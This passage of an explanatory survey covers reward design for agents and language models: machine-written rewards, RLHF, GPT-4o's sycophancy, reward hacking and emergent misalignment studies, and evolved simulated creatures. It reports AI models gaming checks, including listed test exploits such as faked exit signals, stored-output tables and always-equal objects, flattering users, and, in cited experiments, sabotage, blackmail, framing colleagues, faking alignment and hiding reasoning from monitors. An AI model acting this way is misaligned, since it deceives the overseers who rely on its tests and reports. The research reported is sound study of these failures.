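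The eight rewards came from the same model and the same request, so the spread came from chance in the drafting and the training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) separated these two sources in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, using a different task in which an agent in a grid must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They trained agents on five machine-written rewards, with five random starting points for each. The choice of reward accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in success, with an uncertainty range of 66% to 100%. On tasks like this one, success with a single draft depends heavily on chance, so a designer gains a lot by training agents on several drafts.

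### Which parts of the loop help

BIRD represents 14 published methods as settings of one program and compares six of them, including Eureka, on 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards, and on each task every method used the same learning algorithm. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth, CARD, trained four.

The results were surprisingly close. REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards and combines their members, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. None of the other methods consistently beat the rest. CARD did worse than the others, but by less than expected from the tenfold difference in training. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because the model mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms instead of redesigning the reward.

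The team then tested 30 design choices one at a time, by turning each on in up to three of the methods on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- Saving versions of the policy during training and evaluating the one with the highest return under its own reward, instead of the last one.
- Giving the model its feedback as a summary.
- Scoring candidates by whether they completed the task.
- Including the last four exchanges in the request to the model.

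Two of Eureka's main ideas, showing the model the environment's source code and giving it statistics for each reward term, did not clearly help in the BIRD experiment. This conflicts with Eureka's finding that the statistics helped considerably. The two tests used different tasks and language models, and a newer model may need less guidance. The BIRD experiment also had only nine tasks, so it could have missed modest benefits.

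Another experiment supports Eureka's case for revision, but only on hard tasks. The team divided a budget of 16 drafts between rounds in different ways. The division made no difference on seven of ten tasks, but writing all 16 drafts at once gave the worst results on three of the harder ones.

To test whether combining simple design choices could improve results, the team started from an existing method called RDA and tried 24 configurations on four tasks. The resulting method, ERA-U, adds five choices to RDA, such as asking the model to explain its design before writing the code. A second version, ERA-S, differs only in how it ranks candidates. The two versions took the top two places in a ranking across all the tasks, and still did when the team excluded the tasks used in development. ERA-S clearly beat REvolve, and ERA-U clearly beat RDA.

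### Judging by score or by video

ERA-S, like Eureka, chooses the best candidate using a score that comes with the benchmark, either a success check or the reward the benchmark's designers wrote. The BIRD paper calls such methods supervised. ERA-U and RDA are unsupervised, meaning they have no access to this score during a search. Instead, a vision-language model rates how well the robot did the task, based on 20 still images from each run.

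An unsupervised method can work on a task for which nobody has written a score, but the judge can only rate what the images show. Images can show whether a button has been pressed, but they may not show how hard a sponge is pressed into a patient's skin, and 20 stills give little information about speed. RDA was less consistent on two groups of tasks where force or speed matters: Assistax, in which a robot arm helps a patient, and HumanoidBench, in which a humanoid robot walks and crawls.

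People also have difficulty judging from video how well a robot has done its task. Two members of the team watched 257 clips of trained robots and rated how fully each one had completed its task. On the simpler arm tasks, such as pressing buttons and opening drawers, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score. The correlation was 0.36 on Assistax and 0.26 on HumanoidBench.

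These two low figures seem to have different causes. On Assistax, the raters' scores averaged 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.24 for the benchmark. The arm often held a plausible pose near the patient, and the raters couldn't tell from the video whether the tool was touching the right place. On HumanoidBench, the raters' scores averaged only 0.10, against 0.33 for the benchmark. The benchmark scores were too high in this case, since the raters could see that the robot was not really walking.

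The vision-language model was least reliable on the best policies. Its ratings differed from the benchmark score by 0.42 on average for high-scoring clips, about twice as much as for low-scoring ones. A search that uses such a model to rate candidates may stop improving once most of them are fairly good. ERA-U partly addresses this problem by supplying measurements, such as the robot's speed, along with the images.

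ERA-U also depends indirectly on the benchmark score. Its searches never use that score, but the team compared the 24 configurations by how often the resulting policies succeeded. Tuning such a method for a task without a success check would require another way to compare configurations.

### High scores for flailing

The two raters also judged how natural each robot's behaviour was, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected the task to be done. On HumanoidBench, 70 of 73 ratings were the lowest possible. Nine of the 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. The robots flailed their limbs while moving forward.

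HumanoidBench's reward for walking multiplies terms for an upright posture, a forward speed near 1 metre per second and low effort. It doesn't require the robot to take alternate steps. To check that the reward was at fault and not the training, the team wrote two movements by hand. One had the robot hop along facing backwards, and the other had it rock in place. Both earned about as much reward as the trained policies.

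On Assistax, one policy learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's reward. At one point, the simulated arm pressed on the patient with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The reward's contact-force terms did not prevent this. A second reward in Assistax, which represents the patient's preferences, gave the policy a low score. The search could have used that score to reject the policy, but did not.

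The study was small, and both raters had co-written the paper. They knew the study's purpose but not which method had produced each clip. Their ratings agreed less on naturalness (correlation 0.54) than on completion (0.83). They rated 11 of the 75 clips they considered largely successful as very unnatural. Most people would object to a force of 3 kilonewtons on an arm even without a larger study, but this evidence isn't enough to estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

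### Gran Turismo without a fitness function

Good sportsmanship in racing is hard to score, and writing it into GT Sophy's reward took experts a long time. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, gave a language model one sentence instead: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". (This is Michel Ma of the Mila institute, not the Ma who led Eureka.)

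Their system writes ten reward functions per round and trains agents on five of them. A vision-language model compares the agents in pairs, using 15-second video clips and recorded data such as speed and position. A language model uses these descriptions to decide which agent in each pair is better, and the system ranks all five. One of the researchers then watches the top-ranked agent and writes comments for the next round.

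To choose which five of the ten rewards to train on, the system checks each against its earlier choices between agents. If a reward agrees with $P$ of $n$ choices, its score is

$$\frac{2P - n}{n}$$

A reward that agrees with eight out of ten choices scores 0.6, and one that guesses scores about 0. The researchers found that this score predicted the later results comfortably better than chance only after about 100 choices. Each search made only ten choices per round over four rounds, so the filter probably had little effect.

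They ran the full system ten times and compared it with two reduced versions. One wrote a single reward per round, as Text2Reward does, and kept the human comments. The other kept the ten drafts but got its comments from a language model instead of a person.

| Version | Runs that met the limits on collisions and leaving the track | Runs with a better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
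| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| No human comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Removing the human comments did far more damage than removing the extra drafts, and the agents then tended to exceed the limits on collisions and time off the track. All the races took place on one track with one car, against the game's built-in opponents, so the system may not match GT Sophy under other conditions.

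Ten people who knew the game also compared pairs of agents, using video alone, and agreed with one another 79% of the time. The model agreed with them 74% of the time when it had both video and recorded data, 71% with the data alone and 63% with video alone. Since guessing would give 50%, most of the model's ability to judge the racing came from the data.

The machine-written rewards used much the same terms as GT Sophy's. All 200 included terms for progress, collisions and staying on the track, and 91% included one for smooth driving. The weights were more of a problem than the terms. Nearly all the rewards, including those that had produced poor drivers, could be made to correlate almost perfectly with the best machine-written one by changing their weights. But when Ma and colleagues retrained an agent with weights corrected in this way, it finished higher and collided more often, which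 shows that rewards can correlate almost perfectly and still produce differences in behaviour that matter in racing.

### Diagnosing a faulty draft

Wang and colleagues treat a bad reward as a bug to identify and fix. They mainly studied grid tasks in which an agent has to complete several steps before it receives any reward. They found two common faults in the reward code that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote.

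The first fault is called reward flooding. In the task with the key and the door, one reward drafted by a language model gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal in about 5% of attempts. The reward in the bicycle experiment had the same fault 28 years earlier.

The second fault is misunderstanding the software, for example by using the wrong number for an action or requesting information that the environment doesn't provide. These errors disappeared from the accepted rewards when the researchers gave the model a complete description of the environment's interface.

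The repair method trains an agent on the draft reward for 500 attempts and then checks the results against simple rules. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the program warns that the agent may be collecting reward without doing the task. If the average reward is below 0.1 and the agent succeeds less than 10% of the time, it warns that the added rewards may be too weak. The model then revises the reward, up to three times.

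| Method | Success with key and door | Success in a corridor task |
|---|---|---|
| No added reward | 2.3% | 11.7% |
| One draft | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Repaired draft | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Human-written reward | 100% | 29.2% |

The repair method didn't help everywhere. In a small grid with lava, agents using the repaired drafts succeeded 54% of the time, compared with 64% for agents with no added reward.

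The improvement may have come from the list of common faults in the revision request rather than from the specific warnings. When the researchers kept the list but removed the warnings, success was still 87.6% on the first task and 70.7% on the second. With neither, it fell to 68.6% and 11.5%. In a stricter test, the researchers gave three language models the list and a full description of the interface before the first draft, on two tasks. Repair then changed the success rate by between −6 and +16 percentage points, and none of the six differences was statistically reliable. A designer might get much of the benefit by warning the model about these faults at the start.

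The rules also raised false alarms. In two simulated running tasks, the environment never reports success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero alongside average rewards of around 2,000 and warned of reward hacking every time. The model responded by removing useful terms. Wang and colleagues replaced the rule with one that checks whether the return is rising or falling. This stopped the false alarms but did not clearly improve the agents. For a one-legged hopping robot, using the same number of attempts for ordinary training with the original reward gave a return of 882, compared with 525 for the original repair method.

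### What the designer still has to supply

These systems write reward terms, choose weights and retrain agents, but each relies on a standard that someone else supplies. Eureka needs a fitness function, and the repair method of Wang and colleagues needs a reliable signal of success. The Gran Turismo system uses a person's comments on the agents instead of a fitness function during the search. Its researchers still needed numbers to compare the finished agents, and they took the limits on collisions and time off the track from the worst of five GT Sophy agents. GT Sophy's hand-written reward therefore helped define what counted as good sportsmanship.

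A written description is not enough on its own. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave a language model very detailed descriptions of the reward they wanted, without letting it train any agents. The resulting rewards were often no closer to the intended one than those the model wrote with no description of the reward. Descriptions can also be wrong. The BIRD team found some inaccurate task descriptions, and some camera angles that hid the outcome the vision-language model was supposed to rate. The model had scored those clips anyway, and nobody noticed the problem until people looked at them.

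Having a language model write the reward saves the designer more work when success is easy to check. In 20 of Eureka's 29 tasks, the fitness function was a yes-or-no test of whether a pair of robot hands had done something specific, such as turning a cup by 180 degrees. Such a test is much easier to write than a reward that guides the hands to that result, which Eureka wrote. The designer saves less work when how the agent does a task matters as much as the result, because a score that captures this may be as hard to write as the reward.

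Ma and colleagues produced two policies for a running humanoid, one with the usual fitness function and the other by having a person describe in words what was wrong with each attempt. The second ran a little more slowly, but a large majority of the 20 people who watched both preferred it, and its gait looked safer and more stable.

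## Rewards for training language models

Developers also use rewards to train language models. A model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then to imitate good example answers. Reinforcement learning usually follows, with the language model as the policy, the prompt as the starting state and the answer as the action. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a cycle in which the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely.

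In the hungry-thirsty task, the designer could count the steps an agent spent not hungry. Nobody has a similar formula for the quality of a language model's answer, so the reward is a proxy. Developers mostly build it from people's comparisons of answers, written principles or mechanical checks.

### Scores learned from comparisons

People struggle to mark essays out of ten consistently, but they can usually say which of two they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer collects many such choices and uses them to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that gave the odds of a person preferring a merge to a blocked ramp, connects the scores to the choices:

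$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and another 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula predicts that a person will choose the first answer 82% of the time. If the person does choose it, training widens the gap between the scores a little. If the person chooses the other answer, training narrows the gap with a correction about four and a half times as large, because the formula had rated that choice less likely.

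Adding 10 to both scores would leave the prediction at 82%. A score of 2.0 therefore means only that people would probably prefer the answer to a lower-scoring one for the same prompt, not that the answer is good.

The reward model measures which answer looks better to a rater, so it doesn't capture anything the rater can't see or doesn't check, such as whether a cited article exists. It also combines the preferences of raters who disagree into a single score. If 70% of raters prefer a brief answer and 30% a detailed one, the best-fitting model scores the brief answer $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ higher, and a policy that only maximises the score will give everyone the brief answer.

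Small biases in the choices matter for the same reason. If raters pick the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, the longer answer earns about 0.4 points more reward, and the policy can gain those points on every prompt. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), lists an authoritative tone and neat formatting among the features that models learn to exaggerate because raters often approved of them.

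### Written principles and mechanical checks

A language model can replace the human raters and grade answers against a written text. Anthropic introduced a version of this method, called Constitutional AI, in 2022. The text may be a short list of general principles or a rubric, which lists scoring criteria for one kind of task. A rubric for medical questions might give two points for naming the main side effect of a drug and one for saying when to see a doctor.

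Having a language model grade answers against a written rubric is cheaper than hiring raters, and anyone can read the rubric and object to it. But the reward measures only whether the grading model marks the answer as meeting the rubric. An answer that meets every criterion but also includes dangerous advice still earns full marks if the rubric doesn't mention such advice. Wang and colleagues write in their survey that the reward also inherits the grader's blind spots and stylistic preferences, which the trained model can learn to exploit.

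Graders can also misapply a standard that people find clear. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) reused a set of tests for harmful behaviour on small open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The original graders had marked gibberish, confusion and academic discussion as signs of bad intent, so the team replaced them with a single, stricter rubric. The graders were used only to evaluate finished models, but if their scores had been used as a reward, the same errors would have taught a model to avoid academic discussion.

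Verifiable rewards come from automatic checks instead of judgement. A program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code on unit tests, which give it chosen inputs and check the outputs. The reward is typically 1 for passing and 0 for failing, so tone and length don't affect it.

A reward based only on the final answer measures only whether that answer is correct. If a correct answer earns 1, a random guess among four options earns 0.25 on average, and a lucky guess earns as much as a careful proof. The survey warns that this kind of reward encourages models to guess and then fabricate reasoning. Many tasks also have no answer to check. Companies therefore combine several sources of reward. OpenAI's considerations include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written Model Spec, and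 whether users like it.

### The penalty for drift

A reward model has mostly learned from answers resembling those of the model at the start of training. Its scores for very different text are extrapolations. Early in training, higher scores tend to mean better answers, but a strong search eventually reaches text where superficial features dominate the score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

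$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The policy that maximises this expression multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a factor that depends on its reward:

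$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives a frank answer 99% of the time and a flattering one 1% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores the flattering answer 2 points higher.

| Price of drifting, $\beta$ | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 97% |

The penalty limits the effect of errors in the reward, but it also limits improvements. If the rare answer were better and deserved its 2 points, the penalty would hold it back just as much. Unlike potential-based shaping, the penalty is meant to change the best policy.

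In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) treats the same multiplication as an economic choice. In his model, tilting towards one fixed set of preferences helps when those preferences are stable and correct. But it reduces flexibility when users want different things, and it can amplify errors in the learned reward.

### GPT-4o's flattering update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later and published two explanations.

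The update combined several changes, including new uses of feedback, memory and more recent data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the effect because it can favour agreeable answers.

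A useful signal can make the total reward favor flattery if its weight is large enough. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the frank answer leads by 0.1. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2. OpenAI published neither its weights nor any measure of how much the flattery increased, so outsiders can't check how much the thumbs signal contributed.

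A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but a thumbs-up is harder to interpret. Someone who asks whether to quit their job may enjoy an enthusiastic yes and give it a thumbs-up long before finding out whether it was good advice. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the model's sycophancy, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those that guided the release decision measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences, so it measured approval in much the same way as the new reward did and was unlikely to show that approval was the wrong target.

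Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. They hadn't been asked to check for sycophancy, and several were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI weighed these impressions against good metrics and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

As a stopgap, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and then restored the earlier model. It also promised longer-term changes:

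- Problems with personality, reliability or deception can now block a release, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the numbers look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Some users can try a new model early and comment on it directly.
- Feedback will give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

The last item is the only one that changes the reward, and it is the hardest to carry out. A button press comes within seconds and applies to one answer, while satisfaction months later depends on hundreds of answers and on the rest of the person's life.

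### A reward for being nerdy

A year later, OpenAI traced a less harmful habit to a single reward. Beginning with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched.

ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including a playful one named "Nerdy". Nerdy produced only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without creature words such as "goblin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with these words higher.

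OpenAI gave this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that prompt. The developers had also reused some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, so later models learned the habit by imitation. The Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5, yet that model mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor.

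OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. The goblin mentions were harmless, and they were easy to trace because the word is rare and searchable. A habit such as sounding slightly too certain might spread in the same way, but a word search would not find it.

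### Passing tests without solving the task

Verifiable rewards should avoid errors of taste like these, but a program can pass its tests without doing its job. Researchers who study this deliberately leave loopholes such as the following in training tasks:

- The code ends the program before any test has run, with an exit signal that the test software interprets as success.
- The code recognises the inputs in the tests and returns the expected outputs from a list.
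- The code returns an object that claims to be equal to anything, so every comparison succeeds.
- The code adds a settings file that the test software loads automatically, and this file changes the results.

Ordinary tests leave a wider gap, because they can only try a few cases. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured it on 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. Each task comes with a written specification and two sets of tests. The coding agent can see the tests that check features one at a time. Hidden tests check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables in one query and group rows in another, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

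$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Nearly all the agents passed almost every visible test. The largest gap between visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines. On tasks with more than 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, with a program passing every visible test and no hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table that matched the test inputs to stored outputs.

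More search did not reliably close the gap, and widened it in some settings. Agents built on stronger models had smaller gaps, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still had a gap of 43 to 48 points under all three search methods.

Zhao and colleagues call $\Delta$ the reward hacking gap, reasoning that a program that really meets the specification would pass both sets of tests. But an honest programmer who builds each feature correctly and then fails to connect them would also produce a gap. The table of stored outputs is clearly an exploit, but many of the other failures may be ordinary bugs that the agent had no reason to fix because the visible tests didn't catch them. The difference matters when judging whether the agent is cheating, although both kinds of failure are equally misleading to someone relying on the tests.

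### How often models exploit a check

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured how often models exploited shortcuts in the evaluation when given tasks that involve using tools. The rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 0.9% for GPT-4o and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Some models tried to change the constraints of a task they were struggling with. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for their successors.

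*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, compares the figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero with 0.6% for its sibling model, DeepSeek-V3. R1-Zero had additional reinforcement learning. The difference suggests that this training encouraged exploits, but the comparison covers only one pair of models on one benchmark.

The survey also argues against combining different kinds of reward hacking into one rate. Claude models, for example, had no exploits on one benchmark but a gap of over 40 points on the other. The survey recommends that researchers report whether the agent could see the tests, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

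Models can also exploit code outside the tests. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks with loopholes, the open model GPT-OSS-120B learned to bypass the tests by swapping the program that runs commands for a dummy that always reports success.

### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

The goblins spread from one personality to the rest of ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) tested whether cheating on coding tasks could spread in a similar way. According to two later replications, Anthropic's researchers first taught a pretrained model about specific exploits, either by training it on invented documents about them or by describing them in the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks where the exploits worked, taken from Anthropic's real training process. Finally, they tested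 it in unrelated situations.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises a result in which models that learned to exploit the tests also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims, though nobody had rewarded these behaviours.

The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, in which the developers added a line to the training prompt saying that hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to hack, but the other misbehaviour mostly did not appear. A likely explanation is that the model has read many texts in which cheats are dishonest in other ways too, so rewarding it for cheating that the prompt forbids pushes it towards that kind of character. If the prompt permits the hack, the model is following instructions when it writes the same code.

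Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, using 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that honest solutions failed. After training, they tested the model on ten measures of misconduct. In one scenario, the model works as a trading assistant and can gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the law. In another, it can use blackmail to stop people from installing a system that would monitor it.

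Without the added line, the model's misconduct score rose as it learned to hack, but the score did not rise in runs where the model never learned to hack. With the line, the model still learned to hack, but its score stayed close to that of models that never had. Closing the loopholes in the training tasks also prevented the rise.

Jose and Stastny then tried to give the permission in advance. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to find faults. The model came to defend this view, even in debate. But after it learned to hack, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. A model's stated beliefs about its reward are therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from that reward. They tested only one model, and developers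 could use far more documents.

Golechha and colleagues got weaker results with four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. The models learned to hack in most settings, but this did not consistently lead to other misconduct. The most misaligned of the models that had exploits described in the prompt misbehaved at average rates of 4% to 6.4%. One model trained on invented documents framed a colleague in 65% of trials, but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials on the other tests with published rates. The largest model changed little when it learned of the exploits from the prompt.

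Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit in these experiments either. Models that had received such a prompt had the highest rates on the framing and blackmail tests. That comparison used one small model, with a single run for each wording. The replications also differed in their base models, coding tasks and graders, so it is too early to say which of these determines whether hacking spreads.

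A model can also learn reward hacking before reinforcement learning starts. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) gave models a mathematical puzzle that they could either solve or pass by tampering with the program that checked the answer. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count every false pass. When only 1% of the examples for supervised fine-tuning contained tampering, it returned during later reinforcement learning and spread to other kinds of task. Developers often use one model's answers to fine-tune another, as OpenAI did in the goblin case, so an exploit that goes undetected in one model can end up in the next model's training data.

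### What reduces hacking

Closing the loopholes works when the designer knows where they are. Jose and Stastny's repaired tasks prevented both the hacking and the misconduct. For larger programs, the SpecBench results support using tests that combine features. Designers should keep some of these tests out of the reward, because once agents train on a test, passing it is no longer independent evidence of quality.

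Closing loopholes one at a time is less promising. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings governed by regulations, such as finance or immigration rules. For 32 of them, they took a real regulation and removed the amendments that had closed its loopholes. A language model proposed plans and received a reward for good outcomes under the rules. Whenever the model exploited a loophole, the program added a rule against it and training continued.

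The trained model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed, without being told to look for them. The untrained model found 54% when it generated the same number of plans, so much of this came from what the model already knew. New rules stopped the simpler exploits, and the search moved on to subtler ones. Larger penalties and restraints on training slowed the search but did not end it. These results come from a simulator run by another language model, so they are better evidence of how the search behaves than of whether the plans would work in court.

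Several graders can catch more problems than a single grader can, provided they make different mistakes. Jose and Stastny used two in their blackmail test, one reading the whole transcript and the other only the emails, and counted a run as misconduct if either flagged it. In a reward, the usual alternative is to average the graders' scores, but this hides disagreements. Scores of 8, 8 and 2, for example, have the same average as three scores of 6.

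*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses that difference. Its method gives a reward less weight when annotators disagree about it, or when several copies of the agent's value function give different predictions of what will follow. The scores of 8, 8 and 2 would then count for less than the three 6s. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents than with standard methods. The tests used small grids and simulated robots, with three artificial annotators, so they don't establish that the method works for language models. The method also relies on annotators disagreeing where the reward is wrong. If nearly everyone enjoys a flattering answer, the annotators will agree and the discount will be small.

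A model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, is useful for detecting hacking because models often mention exploits there. But Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that when they penalised a model for reasoning about exploits, it learned to hide its intentions while it continued to hack. It is safer to let people or a separate monitor read the reasoning and to keep it out of the reward.

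Even then, the reasoning may not be honest. In one pair of runs, Golechha and colleagues trained the same small model with and without a penalty for drift. Both versions hacked at similar rates, but the one with the penalty more often reasoned as though solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack, despite being prompted to make its reasoning match its answer. The penalty may have discouraged unusual reasoning while having little effect on the hack itself, which took only a few words. Golechha and colleagues don't claim to have established the cause from so few runs. If the effect is real, a penalty meant to limit reward hacking can also make it harder to notice.

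## Fitness functions for simulated creatures

Since the 1990s, researchers have used artificial evolution, which scores whole candidates instead of single steps, to design simulated animals and robot controllers. They have often found that a candidate with an excellent score was useless. The cause could be the fitness function, the simulated physics, or the way the trials were run.

### The evolutionary loop

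*Qualities, challenges and future of genetic algorithms* (Vié, Kleinnijenhuis and Farmer, 2021) describes the usual steps of a genetic algorithm. The program creates a random population and measures the fitness of each member. It then selects parents, combines their genetic code to make offspring, and adds small random changes called mutations. The offspring form the next generation, and the cycle repeats until a candidate is good enough or time runs out.

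A creature's code is its genotype, and the body or behaviour it produces is its phenotype. Mutation changes the genotype, but the fitness function scores only the phenotype. Suppose a genotype contains three numbers that set how far, how fast and when a leg swings. If the parent walks 4 metres and a mutated copy walks 4.3, the program keeps the copy without analysing why it walked farther.

Biologists and programmers picture fitness as a landscape in which better phenotypes are higher up. Vié and colleagues compare the population to hikers who each see only the ground nearby. If the landscape has a single peak, any uphill path leads there, but on a rugged landscape the population may gather on a low hill because every small step from it leads down.

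### Sims's creatures

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved bodies and their controllers together. Each creature consisted of rigid blocks connected by joints. Its genotype was a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node described a block's dimensions and the type of joint that attached it. Each arrow attached another block and set its position, angle and size.

An arrow from a node back to itself produced a chain of similar blocks, up to a limit stored in the node. If a body node repeated six times and had two arrows to a leg node, the creature had twelve legs, and a single mutation could lengthen all of them.

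Each node also contained part of the controller. The program copied this part along with the block, so each of the twelve legs would have its own local circuits. Sensors measured joint angles, contact and the direction of a light. The circuits combined these signals or generated their own rhythms, and their outputs set the forces at the joints.

A typical population had 300 creatures. The best fifth survived, and their offspring filled the other 240 places. The fittest parents had the most offspring. About 40% of the offspring had one parent and the rest had two. A run of 100 generations took around three hours on a computer with 32 processors.

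For swimming, Sims turned off gravity, made the surroundings viscous and scored the speed of the creature's centre of mass. He used the greatest distance from the starting point, so that circling would earn little, and gave extra weight to speed near the end of the run, so that one strong push at the start wasn't enough. For walking, he scored horizontal speed over the ground. The swimmers evolved flippers, paddles and snake-like bodies. Some walkers crawled like inchworms, and others rocked themselves forward by wagging a limb in the air.

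Sims also had creatures compete for a cube placed between them. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their distances from the cube after eight simulated seconds, the first creature's fitness is

$$f_1 = 1 + \frac{d_2 - d_1}{d_1 + d_2}$$

and the second creature's fitness is $2 - f_1$. A creature 1 metre from the cube whose opponent is 3 metres away scores 1.5, and the opponent scores 0.5. Holding the opponent back therefore helps as much as getting closer. Some creatures pushed their opponent away and others covered the cube with their bodies. The overall winner knocked the cube aside with one arm and caught it with the other.

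In most of these runs, each creature faced the best member of the opposing population from the previous generation. The task became harder as the opponents improved, even though the formula stayed the same. The two scores in a contest always average 1, so they can't show whether both sides are getting better. In some runs, one population took an early lead and the other never overcame it.

### Bodies that fell over

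*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of experiments that surprised the researchers who ran them. One account concerns Sims's early attempts to evolve walking. Fitness was a creature's average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like movement, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over. Some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further.

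When a rigid column topples around its base, its centre moves sideways by half its height. A 20-metre column would cover 10 metres, for an average speed of 1 metre per second over the ten seconds, and a column twice as tall would double that. Evolution could therefore easily raise the score from the start by making creatures taller. That takes only a change in the size of a block, whereas walking requires several joints to move in a coordinated rhythm.

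Sims removed the exploit by letting each body settle before he measured its speed. The program first ran the simulation with no friction and no muscle forces until the centre of mass had stopped sinking. A column that was going to fall did so before the measurement began, so the fall didn't count. This didn't penalise height, so a tall creature that could walk could still score well. In the contests for the cube, Sims also placed a slanting barrier in front of each creature so that taller bodies had to start further back. *Evolved Virtual Creatures* links to a video of outtakes that shows other unexpected ways of cheating.

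### Repairs that failed and physics that leaked

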